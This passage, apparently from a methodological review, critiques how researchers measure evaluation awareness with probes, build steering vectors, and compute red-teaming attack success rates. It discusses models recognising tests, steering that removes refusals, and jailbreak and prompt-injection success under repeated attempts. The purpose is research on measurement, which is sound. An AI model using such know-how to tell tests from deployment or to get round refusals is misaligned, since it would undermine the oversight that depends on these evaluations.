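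A probe's high score may also come mostly from recognising the format of the prompts rather than recognising tests. Noël's word-count classifier separates the 400 scoring prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for evaluation and "write" and "me" for deployment. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are requests from real users, such as one for a lecture on project planning. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.595, so matching the prompts for length would not remove the difference. The classifier's higher AUROC does not make it a better detector than the probes, because it learned from labelled examples of these prompts and the probes did not.

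Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format and purpose of prompts separately to test which one probes for evaluation awareness detect. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation. It also classified 94.5% of chat messages as evaluation after another model had rewritten them as benchmark questions. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone instead had almost no effect. When the training data included both formats for both purposes, the share of messages rewritten as benchmark questions that were misclassified fell to 7.2%.

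The same remedy worked for negation in truth probes, but here it leaves another confound. All the deployment prompts came from one collection of chats, and the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. The improved probe may therefore detect the source of a prompt instead of its purpose.

Researchers can also judge a score by comparing it with what the same method would score if there were nothing to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that identify parts of speech. Their control task gives each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control its selectivity. A simple linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 percentage points. A more complex probe was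 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model being probed.

Evaluation-awareness directions come from averages and involve no such training, so Noël adapted the idea. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activations for question $i$ with the two answers. The control direction is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

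where $n$ is now the number of questions and each $s_i$ is randomly +1 or −1. With every sign positive, this is the real direction. Random signs cancel whatever consistently separates the two answers but keep the same questions, model and choice of best layer. Noël calls the result a content-free direction.

On the four Qwen 2.5 models that both studies covered, content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. On the 7B model, they scored 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout, while the real direction scored 0.190. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a random direction and found an AUROC of only 0.517, but they used a single layer, so their control did not benefit from picking the best of several dozen layers and ignoring the sign.

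It may seem odd that a direction without content can separate the prompts at all. If $\delta$ is the difference between the average activations of the two kinds of prompt and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of activations within each kind, a random direction separates them by an expected squared distance of about

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

measured in units of the variance along that direction. When the two kinds differ in many ways at once, this ratio is large enough for almost any direction to pick up some of the difference. Noël's measurements predict an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. Choosing the best layer raises it further.

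The same check gives similar results for refusal. On the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used to build their refusal direction, word counts again give an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone gives 0.799. Noël compared real with content-free directions in 11 combinations of model and concept, across evaluation awareness and refusal. Only three real directions scored more than two standard deviations above the control. The comparison is less informative for refusal because the real directions have AUROCs near 1 and cannot score much higher than a good control. It also tests only how well a direction separates prompts, not whether adding the direction to a model changes its behaviour.

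### Choices that the published descriptions leave open

Noël had trouble reproducing the published scores because the descriptions leave out which layers the maximum covers, whether the averages include blank tokens, whether long prompts are cut short, and which invisible character ends each line. Noël tried 12 combinations of these details that all fit the descriptions. The choice of combination accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component. During the project, changing the line-ending character alone reversed the sign of a main result.

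Prompt layout can also determine whether a model appears to have any evaluation awareness. Manek's released code contains two layouts and does not record which one produced the results. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model has a published score of 0.211, while the control, a set of content-free directions, averages 0.148 under one layout and 0.206 under the other. The published score is about two standard deviations above the control under the first layout and indistinguishable from it under the second. Of the four models, one passes the two-standard-deviation test under the first layout and two others pass under the second.

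Chaudhary and colleagues found a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They formatted the same prompts with three chat templates, which mark where each message begins and ends, and the default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two. They think this is probably because OpenAI had optimised the default template. If so, using each developer's default is reasonable, but the score still partly measures the effect of the template.

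### What remains of the scaling claims

The upward trend with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remains after the one correction that Noël could apply. Larger models often have more layers, so picking the best layer might favour them. Noël estimated how much this selection raised each score and subtracted that amount. The correlation with size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. Comparing the published directions with content-free ones would be a stronger test, but it requires running all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

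The decision to exclude Qwen is harder to assess. If its small models scored highly because they were trained on benchmark data, they should score highly under any wrapper. Noël found that the smaller Qwen 2.5 models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 wrappers. Manek tested for contamination directly by checking whether models could complete the scoring prompts from memory and whether those prompts were unusually predictable to them. Manek found no sign of either. These tests cannot rule out that the models were trained on more general discussions of AI evaluation.

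Manek's other main claim, that larger models represent the difference between evaluation and deployment in earlier layers, has weaker support. It may be true, but the data are not enough to establish it. AUROC is often nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the data can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth and in one case across 83%.

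Noël concludes that the wrapper caused the opposite signs in the two studies. The experiment shows that a wrapper can reverse the sign, but not that one did so here. Both studies built their directions from the same 203 question pairs, so the wording of those pairs alone cannot explain the disagreement. The studies tested different models, and may also have differed in prompt layout or another unstated choice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites the upward trend as a reason to expect that evaluation awareness will not fade, and reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in six further models.

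### Asking the models directly

Researchers can also measure evaluation awareness without probes, by asking a model whether a conversation looks like a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did this with 37 models from seven families. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Scores rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, and instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. Because this method does not depend on a probe direction or a choice of layer, the results independently support a weak upward trend with size.

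However, the models' answers also depended heavily on format. On Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and purpose separately, the best AUROC was 0.622. The AUROC of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the ordinary conversations to 0.508 on these prompts. Adding a system prompt that mentioned testing lowered the AUROC of 21 models and raised that of 14, so the effect of wording again depended on the model.

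Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their responses less when a harmful request was framed differently, such as hypothetically (a correlation of −0.79). Their ability to recognise tests had almost no correlation with the probe score (−0.11) or with performance on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18). Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely related things: a signal in the activations, an ability to recognise tests that relies mostly on format, and how easily rewording disrupts that ability.

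Unreliable measurement could produce some of the same pattern. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the correlation between them is on average the true correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$. If both reliabilities were 0.25, two measures of the same ability would show a correlation of about 0.25, which a study of 37 models would usually fail to detect. The correlation of −0.79 suggests that the direct question is fairly reliable. The probe score may not be, since it changed so much with the wrapper in Noël's experiment. Its near-zero correlation with the direct question may therefore mean that the two measure different abilities, or only that one wording of the probe is too unreliable to show what they share.

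Nayan and colleagues also argue that the signal in the activations is robust. They trained a different kind of probe on labelled scoring prompts for Gemma 2 9B, and its AUROC stayed above 0.98 on altered versions that pushed the model's own answers below chance. But several of these alterations only added text before or after the original prompt, leaving in place the words that give away the label. A classifier using only those words might also have scored well.

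## Contrast pairs and steering vectors

Researchers can also test a direction by adding it to a model's activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. A change doesn't show that the direction represents only the intended concept, even though this test seems stronger than scoring a probe. For example, a vector built from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers can make a model agree with its users more often even if it mixes sycophancy with a topic or an answer letter. Very different vectors can also change behaviour by the same amount on average.

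### From pairs to a multiplier

The simplest method, activation addition, subtracts a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. In 2023, Nina Rimsky and colleagues extended it to many pairs of prompts, as contrastive activation addition. This is still a standard method, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses a version of it.

The contrast pairs come from multiple-choice questions with answers labelled (A) and (B). The researcher appends each letter to the question in turn and records the activation at that letter. Let $x$ be the question, $y^+$ the letter of the answer that matches the target behaviour and $y^-$ the other letter. Over a dataset $D$, the steering vector is

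$$d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D}\left[h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\right].$$

Both runs use the same question, so its topic largely cancels out of $d$. The researcher also randomises which letter marks the matching answer, so that $d$ does not simply encode the difference between "A" and "B". Steering adds $\alpha d$ to the activations at one layer, and a negative multiplier $\alpha$ should suppress the behaviour.

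In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how steering changes the logit difference, which is the logit of the letter matching the behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. They computed this difference at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the average logit difference is −0.6 at a multiplier of −1, 0.1 at 0 and 1.0 at 1, the slope is 0.8. A negative slope means steering moves the model away from the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

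Arditi and colleagues compute their refusal direction with the same subtraction, but their harmful and harmless instructions are not matched. One set might include a request for a weapon and the other a request for a recipe, so the subject matter does not cancel. A model trained for safety also refuses most of the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. The direction can therefore contain the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse it, and the difference in vocabulary that let Noël separate the two sets using word counts.

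### Inputs steered the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the datasets contained questions that a language model had written about a personality trait or an attitude. Earlier studies had mostly reported average effects, but Tan and colleagues also computed the slope for each test question. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

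The answer letter explained part of this. Suppose the slope is 2 when the matching answer is A and −1 when it is B. The average is 0.5, which looks like modest success even though steering backfires on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found such biases in many datasets, but the favoured letter varied. Models were easier to steer when the matching answer was B in a dataset about accepting correction, but they were easier to steer when it was A in a dataset about knowing that one is a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was usually easier.

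These biases appeared even though the training data were balanced. Balancing removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but it does not ensure that the model responds equally to the vector when the letters are swapped. The bias also differs from a fixed preference for one letter, which would shift the logit difference by the same amount at every multiplier and leave the slope unchanged. On some datasets, the letters and the words "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variance between questions, while on others most of the variance remained unexplained.

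Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Some datasets may be hard to steer because the behaviour has no single direction in either model, or because the dataset is a poor sample of the behaviour it is named after. Both models received the same questions, so the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

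Tan and colleagues then tested vectors on prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instruction tended to be easy to steer with it too (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though steering was weaker on average. Vectors transferred slightly better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback for safety work, which often aims to make a model do something it would not normally do.

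### Seven prompt types for one behaviour

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same and varied the text around them. They used 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B. A training prompt could include any combination of the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives seven prompt types, because the positive and negative prompts would be identical if they included none of the three. The researchers built each vector from 250 questions and tested every vector on another 500, all in a single prompt format.

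Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 when they came from different prompt types. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because vectors from the same prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99 across different samples of 200 or more questions. Much of the difference arises because some prompts already include the answer letter, so the model is predicting what follows the answer rather than the answer itself.

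Despite these differences, every prompt type produced a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compares the effects on individual questions. Across datasets, largely the same behaviours were easy to steer whichever prompt type was used, and many of the correlations between prompt types exceeded 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, which a comparison of averages alone would have missed. The vector built from five examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to work on questions where they failed.

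Braun and colleagues also tried to predict from the training pairs whether steering would succeed. Each pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the average, and it often failed when they were scattered. Braun and colleagues take this as evidence that steering works when a consistent direction represents the behaviour.

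This predictor works for datasets built in the same way, but not for comparisons between prompt types. In the thesis, adding instructions made the pairs agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. With an instruction and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough to recover almost the whole vector for most datasets. The repeated text may explain this, as with Noël's wrappers, because the pairs can agree closely on the instruction without agreeing on the behaviour.

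In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of famous scientists, and used GPT-4.1 to score the free-text replies. The separation between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the average score after steering (−0.045). Braun and colleagues measured whether the pairs pointed in similar directions and how far the two groups overlapped, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. A large separation can come from a large confound. Bas and Novak also scored how strongly the steered model showed a trait without subtracting how strongly it showed the trait before, so an easy trait could score well even with a weak vector. Still, their result is a reason not to rely on a simple measure of separation for open-ended text.

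### Why different vectors can steer alike

A small example shows how two vectors can have the same average effect. For weak steering, the change in the logit difference on input $x$ is approximately $\alpha\, g_x \cdot d$, where the gradient $g_x$ gives the sensitivity of the logit difference to each coordinate of the activation. The example uses an invented model with three coordinates, two inputs and $\alpha = 1$.

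| Steering vector | Effect on input 1, gradient (1, 1, −1) | Effect on input 2, gradient (1, −1, 1) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 2) | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and each has the opposite of its intended effect on the input where the other succeeds. Their average effects match because the average gradient is (1, 0, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the average. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, matching an average effect imposes one condition on the vector and leaves 4,095 dimensions free. The thesis results likewise show similar average effects but weakly related effects on individual questions.

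Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim. They argue that nobody can recover a unique steering vector from a model's outputs, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect on them. Let $J_x$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in all the output logits. If a direction $d_0$ satisfies $J_x d_0 = 0$, then

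$$J_x(d + d_0) = J_x d,$$

so adding $d_0$ to the steering vector makes no difference to the output, to a first approximation. The argument is sound where such directions exist, but a single $d_0$ must work for every prompt, and the proof treats $J_x$ as though the prompt did not affect which directions it ignores. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts. That is weak evidence, since 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, however many the model uses.

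Their experiments covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They added random perpendicular directions to each steering vector and scored the generated text with classifiers. The scores differed from the original vector's by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that researchers commonly treat as negligible. They also compared each vector with one from a different method, which uses the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

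The two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. They could still have the same effect if their remaining components compensated. But the comparison is between two steered models, so the scores would also match if neither vector had changed the sentiment much.

A further test shows that the outputs differed. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the next-token logits shifted when they added a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector. The logits shifted 54% to 105% as far as they had under steering itself. They stress that this shift was 27% to 53% smaller than when they replaced the steering vector with a random one. However, replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding one, which by itself would make the shift from adding about 29%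 smaller. The results for Qwen, 27% to 33%, are close to that.

The experiments therefore show that many vectors can get similar scores on a trait, but not that the vectors are interchangeable. A similar average effect is good evidence that two vectors share some influence on the measured behaviour. It does not show that either vector is the model's representation of the concept, because the effect could come from a shared component that makes up only a small part of each vector. Two vectors with low cosine similarity may still represent the same concept, since they may differ mainly in components that have little effect. Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine addresses a similar problem for probes.

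### Changing the topic

The irrelevant components matter when they change something the researcher did not measure, or when they outweigh the concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound to see how much damage it would do. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and grouped the training instructions by topic. They used one training set with the natural mix of topics and another of the same size with about 90% of its examples from one topic.

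Each vector was the average for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. The score combines ratings for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, on a scale from 0 to 2. It fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one, and the skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the planted topic direction. Removing that direction from the vector brought the score back up to 0.583. This recovery shows that the vector still contained the concept and that the added topic had caused the loss.

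In practice, researchers don't know in advance which direction to remove. Xenos and colleagues propose keeping only the directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. On the skewed data, this filter scored 0.543 without any topic labels. Applying the same filter to ordinary contrastive activation addition, with no planted confound, raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 in three models. Unplanned confounds may therefore be common in steering data. However, the filter could also help for other reasons, and Xenos and colleagues tuned its settings for each concept.

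### Changing the format

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast set. Unlike contrastive activation addition, their method uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many separate features. It builds vectors from features that are active together more often on the target prompts than on the contrast prompts. The table shows how far steering reduced toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B. A classifier scored toxicity, and the sycophancy score is the probability of the answer that agrees with the user.

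| Contrast prompts | Reduction in toxicity | Reduction in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Text from web pages | 0.118 | 0.000 |

Toxicity steering still worked after every change, but sycophancy steering stopped working when the contrast prompts were ordinary prose. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, so comparing them with prose picks out features of that format, and the method could not separate sycophancy from those features. Toxic text differs in content from almost any ordinary text, so the choice of contrast matters less for toxicity steering.

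Format cannot explain the whole result, because a new sample of multiple-choice questions also cut the effect on sycophancy by 80%. When the researchers redrew both the target and the contrast prompts, the effect returned to 0.073. So for sycophancy, even a contrast set with the right format may not be enough. A circuit can also depend on which prompts are sampled.

Saadatinia and colleagues also compared two ways to steer refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 89% of a set of harmful requests. With a multiplier of −3, a vector from harmful and benign prompts resulted in a refusal rate of 92%. For their own method, they paired each harmful request with the same request plus a system prompt that made the model comply, and recorded activations at the first word of the reply. The resulting vector reduced refusals to 0% with the same multiplier. They argue that the first vector mostly captured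 the content of the requests.

This is plausible, but the comparison changes too many things at once to establish it. Their method also steered several layers instead of one, and a multiplier of −3 produces different steering strengths for vectors of different lengths. With a multiplier of −5, the harmful-against-benign vector cut refusals to 69%. Arditi and colleagues had also bypassed refusal with a direction built from harmful and harmless instructions, so that contrast can work. A better test would apply the same steering method to both kinds of pair.

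### Changing the answer label

An answer label can be a stronger confound than a topic, because the model's score depends on the label it produces. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to label whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model correctly labeled "Bob is a friend of Alice" as following from "Alice is a friend of Bob". But it gave the same label to "Alice is married to Alice" when the first statement was "Alice is married to Bob", and missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test.

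Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between the cases the model got right and those it got wrong. Almost all the first group were entailments and all the second were contradictions, so the vector contrasted the two labels as well as success and failure. When they applied it only to contradictions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. When they applied it to entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 of 500 answers changed to "contradiction".

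Other checks suggest that the vector changed the label rather than the reasoning. Adding a constant to the label's logit had the same effect on accuracy as the vector did. Applying the vector only at the label token kept its full effect on contradictions, while applying it only during the reasoning before the label had no effect. The table of strengths fits this diagnosis less well. According to the paper, no strength fixed contradictions without damaging entailments, but the table lists perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark for three weaker settings.

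Shuffling the success and failure labels was a poor control. The shuffled vector still flipped every answer, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Shuffling should almost cancel the difference between the groups, but Yuan and Vlachos rescaled every vector to a fixed length, so even a small remainder was scaled up to full strength. At a late layer, where the label dominates the activations, the remainder probably points mostly along the label. Noël's content-free directions could separate two kinds of prompt for a similar reason.

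### Testing for effects on other behaviours

Yuan and Vlachos recommend applying a vector to related tasks that the model already does well, without choosing where to switch it on, and comparing the vector with a direct change to the answer logits. These checks can reveal a label confound that would raise the score on the target task. Reporting the share of inputs that move the wrong way, as Tan and colleagues did, would catch a different problem, because a vector free of label effects could still work on only half the questions.

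*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) screens prompt sets before using them. The researchers fill one shared template with about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, which keeps the format constant. They accept a set of test prompts only if steering a behaviour changes that behaviour's score, and by at least 1.5 times the largest effect that steering one behaviour has on another's score. The second condition is stricter, because a vector that mostly carried verbosity or general agreeableness might well change several scores at once. But the screen covers only the behaviours the researchers chose to score, so a vector could pass while also changing the topic or the preferred answer letter.

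## Seed prompts and attack success rates in red-teaming

Probes and steering vectors require access to a model's activations, but anyone who can send a model messages can red-team it and report an attack success rate. Testers choose harmful requests, make one or more attempts at each, have a judge (usually another language model) assess the replies, and combine the verdicts into a percentage.

In most studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse), the seeds are the harmful requests. In open-ended exercises, the seed is an instruction such as "make the AI behave badly", and the attacker thinks up the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that when testers make several attempts per request, the attack success rate is usually the share of *requests* on which the attacker succeeded. Testers must therefore also decide what counts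 as success over a series of attempts.

### The mix of harmful requests

In this invented example, testers try each request once on each of two systems with different weaknesses. The two seed sets contain the same two kinds of request in different proportions.

| Invented success rates | Fraud requests | Hate-speech requests | Set 1 (80% fraud) | Set 2 (20% fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 30% | 14% | 26% |
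| System B | 20% | 15% | 19% | 16% |

System A looks safer on set 1 and system B looks safer on set 2, although the systems, the attacker and the judge are the same. If $w$ is the share of fraud requests, A's attack success rate is $(30 - 20w)\%$ and B's is $(15 + 5w)\%$. These rates are equal at $w = 0.6$, so A looks safer on any set with more than 60% fraud requests.

No mix of request categories is neutral, since even equal weighting is a choice. A bank has reason to weight fraud heavily, and a social network has reason to weight hate speech. Publishing the attack success rate for each category lets readers apply their own weights, though each rate is based on fewer requests than the overall rate.

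### The number of attempts

Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that one attempt on request $i$ succeeds. If attempts are independent and a request counts as broken when any of $N$ attempts succeeds, the expected rate over $K$ requests is

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1 - (1-\theta_i)^N\right].$$

Two more invented systems show how much $N$ can matter.

| Invented systems | One attempt | Any of 10 succeeds | Any of 50 succeeds | All 10 succeed |
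|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: every request works 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 92% | About 0% |
| D: a tenth of requests always work, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

C looks safer than D with one attempt but less safe with ten. The last column uses the rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. That rule measures how reliably an attack works, while the usual rule suits an attacker who needs only one success.

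Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a real reversal of this kind. Of two attack methods tested on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse with a single attempt was ahead by 15 attempts. They model the probabilities $\theta_i$ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$ this gives

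$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests almost never work, so the rate climbs slowly. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted values describe the chosen requests and could change with a different set. The seeds therefore affect how fast the rate rises as well as where it starts.

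The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on a commercial model succeeded more often when attackers had more attempts. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model reads while working. On one benchmark, such attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and over 99% with 100. The lower observed rate at 100 attempts suggests that the model resisted some attacks far more consistently than others.

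Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies, independently each time, the reported success rate with 50 attempts per request would be 39%.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be soundly compared if they meet two conditions. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, which in practice means the same population of requests, the same definition of success and the same aggregation over attempts. Second, they must estimate those quantities well, so the tested requests must represent the population and the judge must apply the definition of success accurately.

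Their main example is a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. But the new attack was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, while the established one was scored on a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

Huang and colleagues attributed much of their attack's success to the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on 100 requests with two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except under the most random settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with randomness. Greater randomness made success less likely on many requests but raised it from almost no chance to a small one on even more, which makes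 a model less like system D and more like system C.

Another study gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request, but sent the original, unmodified requests only once as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, under a highly random setting, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition alone might explain much of the more elaborate methods' apparent success.

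Some of the 160 requests in that study were not harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. Yet the original study presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure to enforce the policy. The 83% figure for repeated requests comes from the same set, so it also overstates how often the model did something harmful.

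The attack conditions also have to match for success rates to be comparable. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B using the same 100 requests, it succeeded on 77% of them with a system prompt and 47% without one.

A comparison can still be useful despite a mismatch. Under the usual rule, more attempts can only raise the rate, so if the established attack had scored higher with its single reply, the extra attempts given to its rival would not have cast doubt on the result. Published safety documents rarely support even this kind of inference. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection rates at several numbers of attempts on several test sets, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on an internal set of known attacks. Readers cannot tell from these figures which model is more resistant.

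### Instructions to the attacker

When the attacker thinks up the requests, the wording of the instructions can change what gets tested. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each category of harm in detail, while others never explained what counted as harmful.

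Feffer and colleagues took five real instruction texts, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 instruction sets. For physical harm, the levels were harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on one named poison. One attacker model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set and refined them against five target models. The attack procedure and the judge were the same for every set. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

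| Kind of harm | Broad instruction | Narrower instruction | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

A tester using the narrower instructions would conclude that these models are more vulnerable on autonomy than on psychological harm, while one using either the broad or the specific instructions would conclude the opposite. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions but only about 5% of the time with either of the others. Feffer and colleagues suggest that when the instructions name a severe harm, the attacker writes requests that a well-guarded model refuses, while broad instructions let the attacker find requests the model will answer. In other cases, they think, a narrow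 target gives the attacker less to explore.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the details chosen. Each kind of harm has just one example in the last column, so the results for specific instructions come from only three harms. A different form of psychological harm might have lowered the rate instead of raising it. The statistical analysis also has no term for the individual instruction set, the same problem Clark identified with words. Attacks written from the same set probably resemble one another, so the reported p-values may overstate how well the results generalise to new instructions.

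Other features of the instructions also predicted success. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% versus 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% versus 18.7%). Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9%) than short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%), although short instructions did better than long ones once the analysis controlled for the other features. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign the features. Whether an instruction had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from, so other differences between those texts could explain the results.

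To judge the size of these effects, Feffer and colleagues estimated how much the odds of a successful attack typically vary. One standard deviation between target models multiplies the odds by 1.31. The figure is 1.24 between kinds of harm and 1.16 between the original texts, after accounting for the features above. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these changes would raise it to about 21%, 20% and 19%. The estimates are rough because they cover only five models and three kinds of harm, but they suggest that the kind of harm tested can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. The main patterns also held when a commercial frontier model served as the attacker or the target. Feffer and colleagues conclude that testers should publish, or at least describe, their instructions along with the success rate.

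### Small, repetitive and reused datasets

Most jailbreaking studies avoid this variation by using a published list of requests. Beyer and colleagues note that the common lists contain only 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many studies use only a subset of a list, such as 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and often do not explain how they chose it. A researcher can therefore select an easier or harder subset without readers knowing.

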